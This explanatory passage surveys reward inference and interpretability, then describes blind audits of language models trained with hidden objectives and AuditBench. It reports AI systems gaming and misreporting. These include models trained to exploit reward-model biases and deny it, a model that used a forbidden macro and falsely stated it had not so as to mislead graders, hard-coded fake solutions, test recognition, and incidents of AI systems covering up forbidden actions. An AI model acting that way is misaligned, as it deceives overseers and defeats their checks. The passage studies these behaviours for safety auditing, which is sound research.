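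Potential shaping produces many less trivial alternatives. It gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount for later rewards. Take an agent that must pass a halfway point to reach a goal worth 10. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
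|---|---|---|
| Start to halfway | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Halfway to goal | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Halfway back to start | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

Reaching the goal is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under R′. Turning back at the halfway point gives −10 under R′, which is worth −9 after the discount and cancels the 9 gained by getting there, so the agent gains nothing by walking back and forth. Along any path the potentials cancel except the one at the start, which the agent can't change. The same behaviour is therefore best under both rewards, although someone who read only R′ would think the agent was trying to reach the halfway point.

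*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what would remain unknown about the reward function even with unlimited data from a known environment.

| What the learner observes | What stays open |
|---|---|
| A policy that uses all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best, including shaping |
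| A noisy policy that takes better actions more often | Shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible results |
| Noisy choices between stretches of behaviour of any length | Only the rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy choices between complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and the rewards for unreachable moves |
| Error-free choices between stretches of any length | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which of them are zero, as well as the rewards for impossible moves |

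A reward model can learn more from noisy choices than from error-free ones. A judge who never errs picks the better option every time, whether it is slightly better or far better. A noisy judge might pick it 73% of the time when it is slightly better and 99% of the time when it is far better, so the percentages indicate the size of the gap. This works only if the noise has exactly the form the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real people rarely fit such assumptions.

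A stretch can have any length, so it can be empty, in which case its total reward is zero by definition. Comparing a move with doing nothing therefore fixes the constant that remains undetermined in the chatbot case, where every comparison is between two answers.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the only aim is to train another agent in the same environment, since R and R′ would train it equally well. It matters more for an explanation, because R identifies the goal while R′ identifies the halfway point.

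The ambiguity in inferred rewards also matters if the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. A reward of 4 for X and 0 for Y has the same average as a reward of 2 for each, so behaviour can't distinguish them. If X becomes 90% likely, the first average rises to 3.6 and the second stays at 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred from a policy can fit the old environment perfectly and still give an action any average value wherever the probabilities have changed. The result requires a reward that can vary with the outcome of an action, as it does in this example.

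### The person who always picks tea

All of these results assume that the learner knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward and a planner, which is whatever procedure turns the reward into behaviour. Someone who always picks tea over coffee fits at least three descriptions:

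| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks tea out of habit | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Three people can make the same choices between tea and coffee even if the first likes tea, the second dislikes it and the third has no preference. Observing more of these choices won't reveal which preference each person has. In fact, for any reward, there is some planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) that would produce the observed behaviour.

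One would hope to rule out the odd descriptions because they are more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Running the planner on the reward gives the behaviour. A description of the pair therefore already contains a description of the behaviour, and no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
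2. A few lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three pairs in the table. For the habit, the program simply stores the behaviour as the planner. For the maximiser, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. All three are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A realistic account of a person has to state which choices are mistakes and how large they are. Irrelevant numbers, for instance, sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Such judgements add information that the behaviour alone does not contain, so the realistic pair is probably more complex.
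4. Even if someone found the realistic pair, reversing both the planner and the reward would give another pair with the same behaviour and nearly the same length.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are proven for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. Step 3 is a conjecture, supported by evidence that views of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. But step 4 alone shows that we can't use simplicity to tell a like from a dislike.

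The first section required an effective objective to be much shorter than a list of the behaviour. That requirement excludes the made-to-order reward in step 2, but it doesn't settle whether a short reward or its opposite is right, since both predict every new case equally well. This hardly matters for prediction, but an assistant meant to please the person needs the right reward to decide whether to bring tea.

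Armstrong and Mindermann accept the obvious reply that people don't try to make themselves miserable, but they call this a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as rational that observation alone can't supply. They think people understand one another because they share many such assumptions.

Researchers commonly assume that people usually choose what they value and that their errors are random. This rules out the possibility that a person is minimising reward or acting from habit, but it fails when errors are systematic. If a customer always orders the first drink on the menu, and that drink is tea, repeated observation makes the learner more confident that the customer likes tea, even if they don't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which the researcher specifies how far from optimal each person may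 be and the method returns every reward that fits. For example, if a customer who chooses tea may fall short of the best choice by 1 point, tea could be worth up to 1 point less than coffee. The result reflects the uncertainty about what the person values, but it depends on the limit the researcher sets.

Observing an agent in several environments helps more with Ng and Russell's problem than with this one. Researchers separated two candidate goals of the CoinRun agent by moving the coin. If an agent is known to act optimally, watching it in every possible environment would determine its reward except for a constant and the scale, according to earlier work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite. But suppose the café runs out of tea and the customer takes coffee instead of water. That choice still fits all three descriptions: a maximiser who ranks the drinks tea, coffee, water; a minimiser with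 the reverse ranking; and a creature of habit who takes the first available drink on a fixed list. Asking the customer doesn't help either, because the reply is another action that every description has to reproduce.

The theorem covers inference from behaviour alone. Researchers studying a trained network can also examine how it reaches its choices, as they did with the Sokoban players, and they know how it was trained.

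### Reward networks that take shortcuts

Researchers can also examine a reward model directly. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue that this may become easier than examining the agent, because a goal such as "get to the airport" stays simple even when the route is complicated. They trained reward networks on the true reward of simple games, so any flaws could not come from careless human raters.

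In one game, an agent moved across an 11×11 grid to a goal block in one of two corners and earned a reward of 1 for covering it. The network received pictures of the grid from before and after each move. Applying the true rule requires finding the goal in the first picture and checking whether the agent covers it in the second. Gradient maps showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the second picture. The agent hides the block when it reaches it, so Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, "output 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not".

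They tested the guess with pictures that they made by hand:

| Altered picture | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent covering one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks, with the agent covering one | 1 | Strongly negative |

All three results fit the shortcut. The team then trained an agent with this network in a version of the game that had a goal in both corners. The network's outputs were wrong throughout, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise, but the agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The shortcut would cause trouble in a game with an object that deletes the goal blocks, because the agent would head for that object.

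In the Atari game Seaquest, the most influential region was the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. In Breakout, it was the ball, because the score display updates one step too late to be useful. Removing the score display made the Seaquest network's output much noisier but didn't change the Breakout network's output, as the attribution maps had suggested.

But the maps did not predict how well agents would play. With the display, a Seaquest agent trained on the learned reward scored 712, which was 41% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward. Without the display, it scored 540, or 58%. Michaud and colleagues explain that attribution methods treat every change in output as equally important. Multiplying all rewards by ten changes every output but does not affect the agent's behaviour. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best outcomes may change very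 few outputs, yet it can lead the agent to pursue a different outcome.

### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models, of the kind used to train chatbots, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 256,000 tokens for models built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. This method involves no attribution. Unlike activation maximisation, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer, and it also gives the complete ranking.

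One reward model's scores averaged −30.4 and another's 16.6. Adding the same constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change which choices it predicts, so the difference between these averages has no meaning, and the team compared rankings instead.

Two models from the same developer had clearly different rankings. The Gemma-based model ranked variants of "love" near the top, along with "wonder" and "hope", and had mostly violent words and slurs at the bottom. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first and had mostly fragments of computer code at the bottom.

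Some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", also ranked near the bottom. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words appear mostly in rejected, harmful answers in the training data, but they couldn't check because developers document the data poorly. When they searched one model for its lowest-scoring short answers, "Jews" was among them both when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever and when it asked for the worst. A penalty for any mention of the group would explain both results, so the models don't seem to have learned simply that these groups are bad.

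The models also tended to give common words higher scores. After the team controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten models for "the worst thing ever", five for "the greatest" and two for "the best". Word frequency does not measure quality, so the effect may come from the language models on which developers build reward models.

Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between people and models was 0.29, so they ordered about 65% of pairs the same way. Between two models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, while the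 models put it around 320th on average. Of some 7,500 items, people ranked "Black people" about 203rd and the models ranked it 6,591st.

The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, so some of their disagreement with the models is expected. The disagreement between models is harder to excuse, because developers often treat models as interchangeable.

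Single words are a narrow test because a reward model normally scores whole paragraphs, and nobody would give most of the tokens in the search as an answer. When the team searched for longer high-scoring answers, it often found ungrammatical strings with emoji. The rankings also don't show how a chatbot trained with one of these models would behave.

### The same choices with a different starting point

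The ten models differed in developer, size, training data and underlying language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the underlying language model. They first extended the test to 54 versions of the question and to word lists that psychologists use for two broad kinds of value, agency (such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (such as "love" and "family"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower.

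The team found the same difference in the language models themselves, before anyone had turned them into reward models. One way to see it is to treat the difference between two language models as a reward. If training had turned model 1 into model 2, the reward for answer y to prompt x would be, up to a scale factor,

r(x, y) = c(x) + log(p₂(y) / p₁(y))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the models give the answer, and c(x) is again a constant that stays open for each prompt. Used as it stands, the formula favours junk. A token whose probability rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ gets a log ratio of 6.9, though neither model would ever write it. The team therefore multiplied the ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The junk token then scores almost nothing, while a word that goes from 10% to 40% scores 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35.

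By this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons from a Gemma model to a Llama model. The models had 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap between the two scores tended to grow with model size.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model with identical choices and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early on, then stabilised about a third of the way through training. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap. With Qwen, a third model family, the gap remained even with that much data. The gap was also large between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

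Reward models trained on identical choices can thus have different values, at least on questions that the choices rarely cover. Where the data don't determine a score, the network's starting point does, which is a practical version of the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe. The experiment covers only two kinds of value and one-word answers from small models, so the size of the effect on everyday chatbot answers is still unknown.

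### Inside the scorer

Other researchers have applied the methods of the earlier sections to reward models. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) used SHAP and LIME and found a slight preference for longer and more positive answers, which was too weak to explain the scores by itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so each score comes from a few features that people can inspect.

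Reward models seem well suited to attribution because they produce one number and their last step is a weighted sum, so the layers' contributions add up exactly to the score. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) offers free software for this calculation and tests it on two of the ten models that Christian and colleagues studied. In both, the last MLP block was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs of answers in each of three categories.

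Nadaf then replaced each part's activity with its activity on the rejected answer and measured how much the score changed. For one pair of answers about helpfulness, the last MLP block had contributed 5.60 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the first block's activity changed the score by 30.31 points. Across the 64 parts of each network, the average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other.

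So a large contribution did not mean that the part was important to the result. Nadaf suggests that other parts can compensate for a late block, while everything depends on the early ones. The evidence is thin because each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, with only three pairs per model. The large effects in the early layers may also be weak evidence about preferences. Replacing the first block's activity feeds much of the rejected answer's text into the rest of the network, which would change the score no matter which layers evaluate quality.

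### Recovering a language model's reward from its answers

Companies seldom publish the reward models behind their chatbots. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to reconstruct one from a language model's output. They used two very small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and a reward they knew, which came from a classifier that detects toxic text:

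1. Train the language model with the known reward so that it writes less toxic text.
2. Pair non-toxic outputs of the trained model with toxic outputs of the original one.
3. Train a new reward, a weighted sum of the original model's internal activity, to score the non-toxic text higher. A mistake costs twice as much as a correct gap of the same size earns.
4. Compare the new reward with the known one, and use it to train the language model again.

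The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, though the paper's abstract gives 85% as the maximum. The table shows how often the language models produced toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a reward | 12.4% | 23.7% |
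| Trained with the known reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Trained with the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked as well as the original. The larger model is a weak test because even the original reward barely reduced its toxicity.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they appear. The training pairs already contrasted toxic with non-toxic text, which in effect supplied the subject of the reward. Someone auditing an unfamiliar chatbot wouldn't know which contrast to look for. An ordinary toxicity classifier trained on the same text might do equally well without revealing anything about the language model. The recovered rewards were also slightly more accurate than the known one, whereas a faithful copy would have reproduced its mistakes.

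Joselowitz and colleagues also found that their method did not identify a unique reward. They saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Eight of the saved versions classified text about equally well, but some gave large positive scores to harmless text and others gave large negative scores to toxic text. They regard this as a strength, because the versions could represent different human preferences. But all eight came from one training run, so the differences between them are evidence about the method rather than about human preferences.

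*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) makes the ambiguity more explicit by estimating a probability distribution over rewards. A wide distribution means that many different rewards fit the same answers. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward through comparison, then searches it for features linked to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

Even a perfect method of this kind would recover the reward that best explains the model's answers, which may differ from the reward used in training. It should return "reach the end of the level" for the CoinRun agent in levels where the coin has been moved, although training rewarded the agent only for collecting coins. In a harder test, auditors try to find a model's hidden objective without being told what it is. Anthropic ran such a test with a model it had trained to exploit the errors of reward models.

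## Blind audits of language models with planted objectives

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which they gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find it. The teams did not know how Marks's group had trained the model. Because Marks's group knew the objective, they could mark each team's answer right or wrong, which nobody can do for an ordinary model.

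### Fifty-two invented biases

According to Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its planted objective was to give answers that reward models score highly, even when the high score is a mistake. Marks's group invented 52 such mistakes, or biases. Reward models supposedly prefer recipes that contain chocolate, for example, even if the dish is an omelette. The training had three parts:

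1. The group generated documents that described the 52 biases as real findings, and trained the model on them.
2. It trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases in its answers.
3. It trained the model not to admit why it behaved this way.

The other five biases tested whether the model had learned something more general than 47 separate habits. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, and Anthropic describes a general tendency to do whatever the model believes reward models rate highly. The 52 behaviours, which include putting chocolate in an omelette and breaking coding conventions, have nothing else in common.

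This is why Marks and colleagues call it an objective rather than a list of habits. "Give answers that reward models score highly" is much shorter than a list of 52 behaviours, and it predicts the model's behaviour in new cases, as an effective objective should. The held-out biases served the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun.

The short description "behave like the AI systems in the documents" also fits the five held-out biases, because the documents discussed language models that exploit these biases. Marks's group also tested the model on biases introduced only at test time, which help to distinguish between the two descriptions because no training document had mentioned them.

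### Three teams out of four

After open exploration, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours, then had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

All three teams that had a sample of the training data found the planted objective. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, the tool from the Dallas case that rewrites a model's activity as a few active features. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25* reports that another of the successful teams had no access to such features. It found the objective by writing the start of the model's answers in the style of private notes and letting the model continue. The fourth team, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, did not find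 the objective.

The auditors' clues came from several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Many odd habits, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe |
| Asking the model to rate itself | A score of 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy |
| Starting the model's answer for it | Occasional remarks about not mentioning reward models |
| Internal features | A link between the odd habits and training text about reward-model biases |
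| Training data | The documents that describe the biases |

Finding the documents was the breakthrough, because a team could then read the list of biases in them or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

The one team that failed had no access to the training data, which Anthropic therefore calls crucial. But that team also had no access to the model's internal features and couldn't write the opening of the model's answers, so its failure doesn't show which of these it needed most. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, because there were only four.

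### Reading the model or searching its data

The fastest team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One of them was most active on documents about reward-model biases. At first this looked like a way to extract knowledge the model was concealing.

Marks's group then tried a simpler method, using the same sentence as a query in a search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning. The search found the incriminating documents just as well. The sentence and the documents both discuss AI systems that misbehave, so the team may not have needed the model to find them.

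The features were more useful when the auditor started from a behaviour, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. A search with that recipe as the query returns other recipes. But while the model writes such a recipe, features for reward-model biases are active alongside those for cooking. Switching the bias features on and off showed that they help cause the model to add chocolate. This intervention is much better evidence than the search result because it connects the documents to what the model does.

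The autoencoder's training text included the invented documents, which gave its features an advantage that a real audit might not offer. Anthropic researchers later found that automated auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on text that included such documents and failed with one trained without them.

### An open copy of the model

Outsiders could not study the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and released the result in December 2025 (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Their model also exploited five held-out biases. A version trained on the same documents, but otherwise only to imitate high-scoring answers, generalised less well. Whether training plants an objective therefore depends on the method, and researchers have to test for it each time.

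It was harder to get information about the biases from the copy than from the original model. The original group had the model write the user's side of the conversation, which revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and had it continue a description of "the assistant" in the third person, which did so in 11.4%. With the copy, both rates were close to zero.

Internal evidence was more promising. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used an existing autoencoder that had not been trained on the invented documents and examined its 20 most active features. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, for instance when it added a country's population in brackets, wrote a needless decimal point or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text,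 so its usual label would not have made an auditor suspicious. The replication did not include a blind audit, and the researchers say they don't know whether the feature would have helped in one.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an AI agent that investigates 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers.

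The team planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on documents that describe it or on conversations that demonstrate it. It also trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker and a stronger form of that training, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Most of these behaviours are closer to habits than to objectives, so an auditor has to find out what the model does, whereas Marks's teams also had to find out why.

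The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then submits ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeds if any guess matches. The team tested 13 sets of tools, running the agent 16 times on every model with each set, for a total of 896 runs per set. The table gives the success rates for some of these sets.

| Tools in addition to conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
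| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

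These figures come from the revised paper. In the March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37% for conversation alone and more than 50% for the best prompting tools.

Unusual prompts help, for example, to expose the model that flatters Anthropic researchers. In ordinary conversation this model behaves normally, because the agent has no reason to say that it works at Anthropic. But when the model has to write the user's messages, it often produces users who introduce themselves as Anthropic researchers, so the agent tries that introduction and sees the model's behaviour change. With this tool the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against admitting their behaviour. None of the tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with this behaviour.

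Internal tools helped most on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admitting their planted behaviour. Across five such tools, the average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The most striking gain was on a model that argues against AI regulation. According to the announcement, the agent found this behaviour in 0% of runs with conversation alone and 88% with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The revised figures are 1 of 16 runs and 14 of 16. But two of the prompting tools reached 15 of 16 on the same model, so the agent could find the behaviour without access to the model's internals.

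The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against admissions. No tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average. An evaluation using only the easier models would have made those tools look much better.

### Clues that the agent did not use

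Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, checking whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent, a mismatch they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because the agent underuses its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could write the opening words of a model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The helper model closes this part of the gap by automatically running many varied prompts.

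Noisy tools also distract the agent. A model steered towards honesty often reports faults it doesn't have, which the agent then investigates. Petri's reports mostly concern sabotage and similar dramatic scenarios, and agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents that didn't. Reading the reports made agents better at finding a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs instead of 17) but worse at finding one with strong views on animal welfare (37 instead of 60).

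Even a relevant clue may not suggest the right hypothesis. For the model that fakes programming solutions, the autoencoder produced features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the solutions were real. Someone who already knows the behaviour can easily confirm that the clue fits, but inferring the behaviour from the clue is much harder. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and the agent in these tests was a fairly small model.

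### Translating activations into text

An autoencoder's features still need labels, and someone has to interpret their combinations. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trained one to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, and work on activation oracles developed the same idea. The describing model learns from examples with known answers, and it can pick up an answer from the wording of a question. If an auditor asks whether the audited model took the user to be Russian, a plausible guess looks the same as a correct reading of the activations.

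Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use neither questions nor known answers. They make two further copies of the language model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a few short paragraphs z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to reproduce the list. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

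‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstruction should be worse. The team measures quality as

1 − (average error / average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.3, the quality is 0.7. The finished translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

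The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, since the two copies could develop a private code. To make that less likely, the team first trained them on ordinary summaries of text. It then tested for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

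An intervention can test whether a translation's content is right. Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The translation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the translation, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activations at that point. The new second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of the other results were garbled.

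Another experiment rules out the explanation that the edit simply promotes the words it contains. A prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and applying the difference made odd numbers much more common, although the edit did not name a number to choose. The team warns that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle and that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public version.

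### Invented details

The translations regularly contain false statements. One translation for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a text on Korean history, named a historical source that the text did not mention. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

The training formula partly explains this, because naming the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which helps the reconstructor get closer to the original. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims harmed the reconstruction most, followed by false claims on the right subject and then unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

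The team therefore relies more on general themes than on details, and on claims that recur in the translations of neighbouring words, because both were more often true. It could check this only for claims about the text, which can be compared with the original, and not for claims such as "the model is hiding something". The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Simpler tools are less able to do this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that reads out concepts with a single linear calculation per layer, although it still needs filtering to remove spurious words.

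The researchers also gave their tool to an automated auditor to use on Marks's model. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor, without access to the training data, found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts with this tool and in less than 3% with other tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found translations that described this as a known bias of reward models.

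That is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed more than five times out of six. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so it had already learned from the invented documents, even though its later training did not include them. When auditors could search just the part of the training data that contained the documents, they did well without the translations, which were almost a distraction.

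### Audits before release

Anthropic has used the translations in pre-release safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview system card, which reports such tests, describes a task that forbade the use of macros in a program. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Its written output gave no explanation, but the translations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

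Testers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the calculator, and an attribution graph, the method from the Dallas case, supported this. The translations also contained references to deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read these references as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive, though a less careful reader could have taken them as evidence of a lie.

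The most important use so far has been to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The researchers translated the activations at 50 random points in each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response if any translation referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed signs of recognising a test in 16% of responses on destructive actions in programming, although it never mentioned a test in those responses. The figure was 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations.

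A response counts if any one of its 50 translations mentions a test, which makes the measure sensitive to errors. If 0.5% of translations mentioned a test by mistake, about 22% of responses would count. The low figure for real conversations suggests that mistakes are much rarer than that, at least on everyday subjects. The measure fell or stayed the same when the team rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and it rose and fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from treating the situation as a test. The team concludes that the measure is suitable for comparisons but not for estimating how often the model believes it is in a test. On one test, the measure found fewer cases of this belief than the model had openly stated.

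Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on such an assessment when it argues that severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that affect a model's behaviour generally, is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now focuses on research that can help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer faults. Another reason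 is a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what had led to these incidents.

Because written reasoning may become less informative, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team had changed its priorities in a similar way a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes that change as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

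### Are planted objectives a fair test?

Success on these models might not carry over to objectives that arise unplanned, because planted ones are probably easier to find. Marks's model was trained on documents that spelled out its objective, and three teams succeeded by finding those documents. Anthropic accepts that real training data may contain no such small, complete explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activity, whereas a fault that develops throughout training could be more diffuse. Shone and Dunlap use this narrow change by comparing each neuron before and after such training, which helped an auditor find the planted behaviour. For an unplanned fault, there may be no suitable earlier version to compare, meaning one that differs from the final model mainly in the fault.

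In another respect, planted objectives may be harder to find than accidental faults, because researchers trained these models not to admit them. The AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from documents revealed it in response to about 51% of test prompts before that training, and about 2% after the stronger form of it. A model with an accidental fault may have had no such training and might reveal the fault if asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reply that a benchmark of models that confess freely would be too easy to be useful, since the worrying case is a more capable model that hides its aims well.

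They respond to the overall objection by varying the training, because nobody knows which method best imitates a real fault. The results support this caution, since the average success rate on the same 14 behaviours ranged from 22.2% on the hardest type of model to 51.3% on the easiest. The success rate for unplanned objectives may fall outside that range.

The games also exclude the possibility that a model has no planted behaviour. The AuditBench agent is told that each model has one, and it can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a real audit, a wrong guess could delay the release of a sound model or send investigators after the wrong problem. The success rates do not measure such false alarms.

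Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer some evidence from faults that nobody planted. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations showed references to Russian well before the model switched, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious hint of Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. The internal evidence had led to a cause that they could confirm independently. But they started from a fault that any user could see, whereas an auditor looking for a hidden objective may have no odd behaviour to start from.
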